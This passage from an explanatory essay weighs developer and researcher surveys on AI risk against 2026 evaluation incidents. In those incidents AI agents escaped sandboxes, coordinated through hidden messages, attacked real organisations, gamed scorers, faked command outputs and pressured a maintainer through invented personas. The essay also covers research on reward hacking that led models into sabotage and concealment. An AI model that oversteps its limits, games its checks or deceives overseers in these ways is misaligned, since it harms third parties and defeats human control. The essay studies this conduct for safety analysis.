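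The companies are acting as you would expect of people who are worried and also want to win, which is roughly how Coxon described his colleagues at Anthropic. Their conduct doesn't fit the theory that the fear is invented. Sincere fear can still be mistaken, and a self-interested warning can still be true. Anthropic says it will postpone the new training run again if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January. The evaluators now working inside the company may be able to tell the public whether it keeps that promise, unless Anthropic redacts their findings.

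## What people who build with these models put first

Employees of companies that train models signed July's letter on pacing. There is less public evidence about the people who rent those models and build products on them, though several research teams have now interviewed or surveyed them. These builders are mostly concerned with whether their product gives right answers, whether anyone can find out why it did something, and whether it leaks data. It is harder to establish whether they also fear extinction, because hardly anyone has asked them.

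### Thirty-five developers of agents

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team. All had built agents for users and had already tried to reduce the risks. Their agents worked in areas such as customer support, banking and running IT systems.

Before the interview, each developer picked from a list of eight principles the three that concerned them most for their product. They then rated how relevant each risk listed under those principles was. Lee and colleagues picked five of the relevant risks at random and asked the developer to rank them by importance and explain the order. Finally, the developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and drew a diagram of its causes, its consequences and the safeguards against each.

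The appendix lists everyone's three principles, and a count of them shows a sharp divide:

| Principle | Developers who chose it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Performance and testing | 24 |
| Transparency and explainability | 20 |
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
| Privacy protection and security | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Human-centred values | 2 |

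Of the 35 people interviewed, 19 raised inaccuracy, more than raised any other risk. Agents make this old problem worse because each step builds on the one before. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time. One developer of an IT agent set a minimum of 80 per cent for its performance, and thought that below this the agent would be harming the system it was supposed to look after.

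Sixteen developers mentioned agent actions that nobody can explain or trace. One said that clients in regulated industries wanted a record of every step. Fourteen worried that an agent would leak company secrets or personal data. Ten worried that someone would attack the tools and data an agent relied on, or that the agent itself would damage them. One agent had already alarmed IBM's security staff by trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. Eight mentioned agents that break their own rules, and eight behaviour that nobody can reproduce. Most of these concerns also appear in David C's warnings.

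The developers ranked risks mostly on commercial grounds. Fourteen considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, 13 whether it would put users off, 12 how bad a failure would be once the product was live, and 11 whether it would break a law or regulation. Nine asked whether clients or the business currently cared about it. These reasons often favour the public too. A developer whose agent answers questions about credit cards said that a hallucination there could not be "just a silly mistake", because it could cost users heavily.

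Some developers also moved a risk up the list because nobody knew how to deal with it. One put leaks of confidential data first because an agent can give away information in many unpredictable ways. Risks with an easy fix tended to drop down the list, so a low rank may mean only that a developer thinks the problem is under control.

### Safeguards that make the agent less useful

Twenty-two of the 35 said that safeguards added to the engineering work, the highest count Lee and colleagues report. Every new check has to work with the agent's prompts, tools and memory, and somebody has to maintain it as attackers find new tricks. Twelve said that safeguards made the agent perform worse, ten that they competed with other business priorities, and nine that there wasn't enough time. Fifteen considered some risks another team's responsibility.

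Many safeguards work by taking away what made the agent worth building. Fifteen developers had made their agents less adaptable, for example by fixing the steps or the form of the answers. Eight had limited the agent's tools or surroundings, seven had made it wait for a person's approval, and five had given it easier jobs. One developer had replaced an ordinary keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, to handle a wider range of questions. The agent's answers were harder to repeat, and the product now follows a "predefined workflow".

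The loss may be smaller than it looks. If a team finds that a fixed sequence of steps is enough, it has learned that it didn't need an agent, and it could have learned this before giving an agent access to a live system.

Other safeguards check the agent's work afterwards without restricting what it does. Fourteen developers used this approach, often with a second model that judges the first one's output. But 17 worried that their safeguards were themselves inconsistent, since many also run on language models. One called the second model "another point of failure". Another had resorted to a disclaimer and described it as "a crappy solution".

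All 35 people interviewed for the study worked for one company, IBM, and had volunteered to discuss risks they had already tried to reduce, so they are probably more alert to risk than most builders. The three people who sorted the answers into themes also worked for IBM at the time, although colleagues elsewhere joined the discussions. The counts show how many people brought up a topic, so a developer who didn't mention prompt injection may still worry about it.

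### Why the developers' silence proves little

Extinction was not among the risks IBM's developers could choose, so its absence from the reported answers doesn't show that they dismiss it. The risks on offer came from a catalogue called the AI Risk Atlas. The entry nearest to extinction was "misaligned actions", which includes an agent that deceives people to achieve its goal. It was listed under human-centred values, and developers rated only the risks listed under the principles they had picked. Only two of the 35 picked human-centred values, so the other 33 had no chance to rank misaligned actions. One of the two put it on their board, where it appears second of five.

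Lee and colleagues say that developers paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses, but only the three who chose the wellbeing principle could rank that risk, and one of them did. The choice of principles is better evidence for the claim, because everyone saw all eight and very few chose wellbeing or fairness.

Their claim that developers also neglected users' privacy is harder to accept, because 18 developers chose privacy and security and 14 raised leaks. The developers seem to have cared about privacy mainly when a leak would make the product look bad or upset a client. They said less about how much information an agent needs about its user.

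The interviewers also asked about the developer's own product. Someone worried about superintelligence would have no reason to mention it when asked what might go wrong with a customer-support agent.

### Not knowing whether the product works

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, studied builders who are more like the furniture retailer. Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 practitioners at organisations ranging from start-ups to some of the largest American companies. Most of them rented a model over an API. The interviews were about how people test their products, so they don't produce a ranking of risks, but they help explain why inaccuracy comes first.

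Teams test their products with anything from formal measurements to "vibe checks", in which somebody tries the product and sees whether the answers feel right. Even careful teams can measure a failure without knowing how to fix it, which is the problem in the title. The retailer might find that its assistant misstates the returns policy in 4 conversations out of 100. The instructions may be unclear, the software may have fetched last year's policy, or the model may have ignored the right one. Changing the instructions could fix the fault, do nothing, or break answers about deliveries that used to be correct.

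An earlier study at Microsoft, which van der Maden and colleagues summarise, found similar results at a company with far more resources. It drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, and reported that teams spent about 77 per cent of their testing effort on manual work and that only 36 per cent had proper ways of evaluating their products.

van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary response to unpredictable output, and an experienced person will certainly notice problems of tone or tact that no score captures. But a vibe check is a poor way to find rare errors. Twenty good answers in a row show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent. A builder who can't tell whether the product fails once in ten conversations or once in a thousand has a good reason to put that question first.

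### The larger surveys

Interviews with 54 people can't show how common a worry is. The largest regular survey of programmers comes from Stack Overflow, a website where they answer each other's technical questions. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that the latest survey was open for seven weeks and drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries.

Nearly half of respondents trust AI if they can verify its work, but 6.6 per cent trust it with important decisions, according to ITmedia's Japanese report *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感*. Almost 79 per cent said it was important or very important for AI to cite its sources when giving them code or technical answers. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* puts the share who worried that AI might replace them at only 17 per cent.

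In the previous year's survey, by Stack Overflow (2025), 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it. Asked about agents in particular, 87 per cent agreed that they were concerned about accuracy, and 81 per cent had concerns about the security and privacy of data. However, it is easy to agree with a statement of concern, and respondents could agree with more than one. The other four of the six statements were about cost, company rules, the time it takes to learn to use agents, and the difficulty of connecting them to existing tools. None of the six let programmers say they feared that agents would escape human control.

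The wording changed too much between the two years to tell whether programmers have become more or less trusting. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow rewrote its question about using AI and stopped asking people whether they were developers by profession. It also warns that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, so people who rarely visit the site are less likely to answer.

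Most of these answers also come from people speaking as users of AI. A programmer who writes accounting software with a coding assistant has to worry about the assistant's mistakes, but she can correct them before any customer sees them. She has that chance because her assistant, unlike the retailer's, doesn't talk to customers directly.

Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, presented results from a smaller survey of 1,048 founders, engineers and product staff who build with AI. About two thirds said their greatest frustration with agents was hallucination or losing track of the context halfway through a task. When monitoring live products, respondents were most concerned about quality, then cost. Evaluation was the most common problem with their technical set-up, and the most common way to evaluate was still the "vibe check", an informal judgement of the output.

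Yet the same people are giving agents more power. Among respondents who build with agents, the share who let them change data rose from 52 per cent to 89 per cent in a year. Agent use roughly doubled, to 95 per cent, which Yaron herself thinks seems high. By these figures, about 85 per cent of respondents now have an agent that can change data, up from about a quarter. The usual safeguards are human approval and limits on permissions, and Yaron found no settled practice beyond those.

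Builders' stated worries seem to be a weak guide to what they will refuse to build. A builder may name hallucination as the worst thing about agents and still connect one to a live system. This isn't necessarily reckless if the agent's permissions are tight, and 97 per cent of those surveyed said AI had been good for their organisation on balance.

The answers about choosing a model are also hard to interpret. Only one respondent in five put reliability among their top three considerations, fewer than chose quality, cost or the ability to use tools. Yaron suggests that reliability has become a minimum standard, which models must meet before builders compare them on anything else. Alternatively, builders may see little difference in reliability between the leading models and expect to ensure it themselves.

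The respondents also had longer-term worries, mostly about their own work. Asked about the drawbacks of AI, 29 per cent named the loss of technical skill, 28 per cent the burden of reviewing AI output, and 22 per cent brittle code. Fifty-nine per cent feared that the code AI writes today will become a liability. Yaron, an investor at Amplify Partners, ran the survey with two software companies, Notion and Vercel, so the sample probably leans towards AI enthusiasts.

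Respondents to an AI engineering survey in 2023, the year of the pause letter, were asked for their probability of doom, slang for the chance that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity. Their answers are mainly of historical interest because they predate most of today's agents. The closest question in Yaron's 2026 talk was whether a leading laboratory will declare within five years that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Two thirds expected one to do so, but this doesn't show how worried they were, since a person could say yes out of awe, fear or cynicism about press releases.

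### What researchers worry about most

Better evidence on extinction comes from people who publish research on AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of them run from University College London between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published papers and received 4,260 usable responses, which they believe makes theirs the largest survey of its kind. Of the respondents, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government.

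Most of them were positive about AI. Only 9 per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in a 2023 survey. Those who were positive may still have considered the risks high. In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 41 per cent of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

O’Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let people answer in their own words. They sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, giving each answer up to three. These are some of the results:

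| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Hallucination and other limits on performance | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk accounts for about 126 answers. A broader definition would raise that figure, because an answer about losing control of AI that didn't mention extinction would have gone under alignment and control. Three smaller categories also overlap with the subject: advanced AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). All five categories add up to 12 per cent, or less if any answer fell into more than one. On this widest definition, roughly one researcher in eight or nine had something like loss of control or extinction as a main worry, a small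 minority but about as many as named malicious use.

Hallucination ranks much lower on this list than builders would put it. More than half of the IBM developers raised inaccuracy, but only 4 per cent of the researchers named it or a similar fault. The two groups may not disagree, because the developers were talking about a product they had to deliver and the researchers were talking about AI in general.

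O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than a potential superintelligence. Their own survey makes this doubtful, because 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had different things in mind, but half of them evidently expected something more dramatic than another useful tool. Few worried mainly about alignment or existential risk, even among those who thought AGI inevitable (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of those who didn't).

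The sample has weaknesses that would affect any of these figures. About four in every 100 people invited gave a usable response. The survey was only in English, and 81 per cent of respondents were men. People who answer an unpaid questionnaire about the effects of AI on society may care about the subject more than their colleagues do.

### A worry and a probability

In 2023 AI Impacts, an organisation that concentrates on existential risk, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals or at major conferences. It asked them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of those who answered gave 5 per cent or more. A journal published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, but the answers date from 2023.

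Two percentages quoted in arguments about extinction risk measure different things. Three per cent is the share of researchers who put existential risk first, while 5 per cent is researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction. People on each side quote whichever number suits them, and one side misreports the 3 per cent as the share of researchers who worry about extinction.

Three imaginary groups of 100 researchers show how little one number tells us about the other:

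| Group | Share naming extinction as main worry | Median probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 say 5 per cent, and 97 worry more about something that is already happening | 3% | 5% |
| Three say 50 per cent and put it first, while 97 say zero | 3% | 0% |
| All 100 say 5 per cent and put it first because it would be so bad | 100% | 5% |

The first group matches both surveys. One of its members might say, "There's a one in twenty chance that this ends in disaster, but fake videos are certain to affect the next election, so they worry me most." She would be among the 97 per cent in London and in the upper half for AI Impacts, without contradicting herself. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggested that people can hold two worries at once, but respondents have to choose between them when a question is about "one thing".

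So the London figure is poor evidence that researchers consider extinction improbable. The AI Impacts figure doesn't tell us much about how often they think about it, because someone who had never considered the question could still write down 5 per cent if it felt like a polite "probably not".

O'Donovan and colleagues also object that the AI Impacts question treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. These objections are largely fair, and they resemble Loi and colleagues' objection to such figures. But an open question elicits what comes to mind first and may miss what people would say after some thought. Each team also chose a question likely to produce the sort of number it expected. AI Impacts studies existential risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues begin their paper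 by criticising the attention such risks receive.

The spread of answers to the AI Impacts survey matters as much as the median of 5 per cent, because the median gives a builder little help in deciding which researchers to believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 per cent of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. Many others gave a chance much lower than 5 per cent.

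### Concerned, and also sceptical

Field's own survey asked for neither a main worry nor a probability. He emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning and received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. They said how far they agreed with nine statements, including these:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
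| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

The first and third figures add up to 120 per cent, so if everyone responded to both statements, at least a fifth agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people exaggerate them. This view is coherent and probably common among practitioners, but commentators who divide them into believers and sceptics overlook it.

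Field does divide them, into people who see AI as a tool that we can control and people who see it as an agent that we can't. He also found that those who knew less about research on AI safety were less concerned. One of the terms he tested was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Of his respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (His abstract says that just 21 per cent had heard of it, but that appears to be the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

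Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing that term and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. When Field gave his respondents a short passage to read, in most cases one that argued for concern, their opinions hardly changed. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the result doesn't support his explanation.

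His comparison between occupations needs even more care. People in industry averaged 3.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and safety researchers averaged 1.6. The gap is very large, but his percentages imply a sample of only about 18 people in industry and 10 safety researchers. Most of those safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

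### Who is missing

None of these surveys randomly sampled the people who train the leading models. The London team's description of its sample groups industry with government, so a scientist at Google and a civil servant would both count in the same 23 per cent. Hubinger, Coxon and the 1,324 signatories volunteered their views. Colleagues who disagree had less reason to speak up, and a list of signatures doesn't show how many of them there are.

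Small and ordinary product builders are hard to find in the data too. IBM has an ethics board and its own software for overseeing AI, while the furniture retailer probably has neither. Yaron's respondents ranged from solo founders to large enterprises, but the two people who look after a shop's website may not think of themselves as AI engineers or have heard of the survey.

The dates are an even bigger problem. AI Impacts' figures are from 2023 and the London team's from mid-2024, before most of today's agents appeared and well before models broke into other organisations' systems. Researchers may have become more worried since then, or decided that better sandboxes would solve the problem. ITmedia dates Stack Overflow's survey to between June and August 2026, around the time OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the results that Stack Overflow and the press have highlighted are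 about trust in everyday work.

A better survey would ask the same people what worries them most about their own product, what worries them most about AI in general, and how likely they think AI is to lead to extinction or something comparable. It would need to include both product builders and staff at the model developers. An engineer might well put inaccuracy first for her product and extinction first for the world, and none of the surveys above would show that.

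## Whether product failures and loss of control have the same causes

An engineer who ranks inaccuracy as the top risk for her product and extinction as the top risk for the world may be describing the same problem at different scales. An agent that went far beyond its task deleted PocketOS's database, and people who fear loss of control expect far more capable systems to do the same with far more at stake. If the causes are the same, a builder who keeps today's agents within their limits also reduces the long-run risk, and each deleted database is some evidence about that risk. If the causes differ, she is only protecting her customers, which is reason enough to do it, and today's failures are little evidence about extinction either way.

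### The argument for common causes

A written instruction makes some outputs less likely, but no part of a model enforces it. Prompt injection exploits this weakness, and eight of the 35 IBM developers brought up agents breaking their own rules. Anyone who gives a more capable system a more important rule will have the same problem, unless developers have learned by then how to make rules binding.

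Training adds another fault because it rewards a measured score and not the intention behind it, as with the coding model that might tamper with its tests. Practitioners call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way nobody intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing program from about ten years ago that kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. It also describes a recent, much more capable agent with the same fault, which was asked to recreate a piece of software. The agent found an unknown weakness in the test system, copied the original program and handed it in for a high reward.

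Operators also can't reliably tell why a model took an action. Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring software can scan this text for signs of trouble. The text is better evidence than the "confession" Crane got from his agent afterward, but it may be incomplete, and nobody can be sure that it matches what produced the action.

These faults lead to a wrong refund in a support chatbot. If a system that does most of a laboratory's research had them, people might not notice that it was working towards the wrong goal, or might be unable to stop it.

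Two harms can share a cause and still need very different remedies, which weakens the argument. Rust damages both car doors and bridges, but repairing car doors is poor training for inspecting bridges. Loss of control requires a model to do more than break a rule. It must also persist when blocked and get around external limits before anyone stops it. The retailer's chatbot does neither, so cases in which a model came closer are more useful.

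### The break-ins of 2026

Three organisations reported such cases that summer. All three had been measuring how well models could hack, which testers need to know before they choose safeguards. In a typical test, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed break-ins at three other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported its case in *Incident Report* (2026).

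| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Internal test | Test built with an outside partner | Government test |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a way through | Supposedly blocked, but open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards off | Filters against cyber misuse, the instructions and action reviews used in products, monitoring of written reasoning | Filters against misuse, monitoring | Filters against cyber misuse |
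| Scale | About 1,200 agents in contact, about 700 in the attack | 6 runs out of 141,006 | 19 actions in 10 runs out of 122 |

None of this happened in a product that customers were using.

In the test at OpenAI, called ExploitGym, each agent was supposed to work alone and get its flag by exploiting one specified weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They report that perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible by the permitted route. Some of the stuck agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software. Over several days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack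 on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model ran about 95 per cent of these agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, ran the rest.

Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

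Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring software worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports, including Fortune (2026), had said that the agents were looking for the answers. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they had also read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. This was a clear case of chasing a score, though OpenAI says its own scorer never made that check, so the attack did nothing for the agents' scores.

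The instructions clearly stated that only one method would count. The agents discussed this rule at length in their written reasoning, then worked very hard to get round it. Many noted that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. One agent paused because its task didn't cover outside systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But 533 agents were active on the board as the attack grew, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined the attack.

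About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes they found were small, obvious trials. Greenblatt's summary of the findings adds that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. The agents also did little to hide their reasoning. OpenAI says its usual monitoring of this text would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. The agents' reasons were therefore fairly easy to read this time, though the agents were already learning to falsify the record of what they did.

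Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI for their investigation, and they needed copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. They couldn't rule out that the copies had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the research model. The best independent account therefore describes the agents' behaviour in detail but provides very little evidence about its cause, which matters most here.

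The behaviour of Anthropic's models was easier to excuse, because their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner had left the connection open. The models had their normal safety training. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and took login details and several hundred rows of data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never caused it to stop.

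Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later dismissed that concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it treated as evidence that someone had staged the environment. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

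AISI ran its challenge with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so they aren't 19 independent failures. That agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and edited its earlier posts when challenged. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but according to Scientific American it considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without instructions to do so.

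The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". A genie grants a wish as worded, and the wisher discovers too late what they left out.

### The case for blaming the tests

Many engineers attribute the incidents to the way the tests were run. The testers told models to break into systems, turned off the safeguards that customers get, and failed to isolate the test environment. Willison described AISI as having accidentally attacked other organisations during a test with the safety filters off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. One of its teams had seen the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp the significance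 of these signs. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) states this interpretation in its title.

Anthropic similarly describes its case as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools). This conclusion suits the company that trained the model, but the facts partly support it. A model that attacks after being told that it is in a simulation and that its job is to attack is mostly following instructions. Ordinary precautions also limited the damage. The registry's security system removed Mythos 5's package, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code from AISI's agent opened it only inside a sealed environment.

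This explanation doesn't cover every case. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. AISI admits that faulty instructions made some of its tasks look impossible to complete within bounds, but in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI's agents had clear rules and wrote down that they were breaking them. OpenAI had also tested its sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

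The rival reading therefore fits Anthropic's case best, AISI's less well and OpenAI's worst. One of the METR investigators, giving a personal view on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot".

Both explanations can be true, just as a burglary takes both a burglar and an unlocked window. The practical question is how much of the trouble would remain with better safeguards. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100 or more. This is good news for builders, and it means that "instructions don't bind a model" is too strong if it suggests that instructions hardly matter.

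It also means that the tendency was there to be suppressed. If one run in ten goes wrong without these protections, one in a thousand might go wrong with them, which is still a thousand failures in a million runs. (The starting rate is invented, since OpenAI's post gives only the ratio.)

The readings make different predictions:

| Situation | If the causes are common | If bad tests and weak security explain it |
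|---|---|---|
| Testers seal the environment and set clear, solvable tasks | Misconduct falls, but agents still cheat inside the test and look for ways out | Misconduct nearly disappears |
| Customers use agents with normal safeguards | Milder versions appear, mostly in long or very hard tasks | Trouble appears only where somebody gave an agent too much access |
| Developers stop rewarding cheating in training | Unrelated misconduct falls too | Cheating falls and little else changes |
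| Models become more capable | The same faults do more damage | Security gets harder, as it would against any better intruder |

The PocketOS case fits either column of the second row. The agent went far beyond its task despite normal safeguards, but it also had a key it should never have been able to use.

### Whether cheating spreads

The third row is the one that researchers have tested most directly. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined whether a model that learns to cheat at programming also learns to misbehave in other ways. The experiment had three stages:

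1. They took a model that had been through pretraining and trained it further on invented documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that everything had passed.
2. They trained it by trial and error on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which these tricks worked.
3. They tested it for misconduct that had nothing to do with passing programming tests.

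The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its misconduct rose sharply on all their tests. Nobody had trained it to sabotage work or conceal its aims, but when the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time. Its detector was only 65 per cent as effective as one from a model that hadn't learned to cheat. When they asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about concealing its aims in half its responses.

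The usual safety training helped less than it appeared to. After training on ordinary chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A retailer that tests its assistant by talking to it, then gives it tools, could miss the same problem.

MacDiarmid and colleagues repeated the training but told the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Apparently, learning to cheat led to other misconduct mainly when the model learned cheating as forbidden behaviour.

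This is the strongest evidence for common causes. It links a common fault in ordinary products, code written to pass the tests instead of doing the job, to the sabotage and concealment that people fear from later systems. But the set-up was artificial in ways that favoured the result. Anthropic had given the model descriptions of cheating and picked tasks where cheating was rewarded. The misconduct was also fairly easy to catch, and the remedy took little effort. A sceptic can reasonably say that the experiment showed both a way for cheating to spread and a way to prevent most of it.

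OpenAI's account is the closest thing to a repeat outside a planned experiment. The company reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model and found that complicated forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the tools, had become more frequent. Training rewarded this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to the attack. Secret communication between agents also increased during the run, and OpenAI thinks it spread from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI couldn't check them as Anthropic could, because it had no second model trained in the same way without the rewards for cheating.

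### Catastrophes that build up

Today's failures might also contribute to existential risk by adding up, even if they don't share causes with loss of control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The standard example is a superintelligence that turns everyone into paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

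The two routes differ in three respects:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each doing local harm |
| How it spreads | Rapidly, through nearly every part of society | Through particular clusters, such as finance or the media, which then affect each other |
| How it develops | It accelerates in one direction, with nothing to check it | Damage builds up and society gets worse at correcting itself |

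Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow route with a story set in 2040. By then, fake video and personalised propaganda have made public argument almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this is fatal, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what is happening. Governments busy with riots at home fail to help each other, and regional wars follow.

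She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But vaccines spread through the same connections, and most economies recovered within a few years. For a very bad decade to become a permanent collapse, recovery would have to fail everywhere, and this is the least supported step in the argument.

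Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to build better monitoring. This is a fair research programme, and she proposes computer simulations to refine the idea. For now, though, the hypothesis is hard to refute because almost any harm from AI could count as a contribution, and she doesn't estimate how probable it is.

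If product failures and loss of control share causes, a deleted database matters as a symptom of those causes. If long-run risk instead comes from accumulated harms, the deletion matters because of the damage it adds. A builder who believes the second account can reduce long-run risk without knowing anything about a model's aims.

Not every failure would accumulate, however. If the retailer's assistant refunds the wrong sofa, the shop corrects its accounts and there is no lasting harm. The harms that build up in Kasirzadeh's story come largely from AI that works as somebody intended, including propaganda, surveillance and automation. Errors are more likely to matter when many organisations are hit by the same one at once, which is a real possibility while most agents run on models from three companies.

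The two routes also call for different policies, and Kasirzadeh wants both. For decisive risks, she proposes central control of the most advanced development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation agreements. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system. The first policy could suit Amodei, who wants to inspect the frontier developers, and the second could suit Richards and colleagues, who prefer to work on present harms.

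### What safety researchers work on

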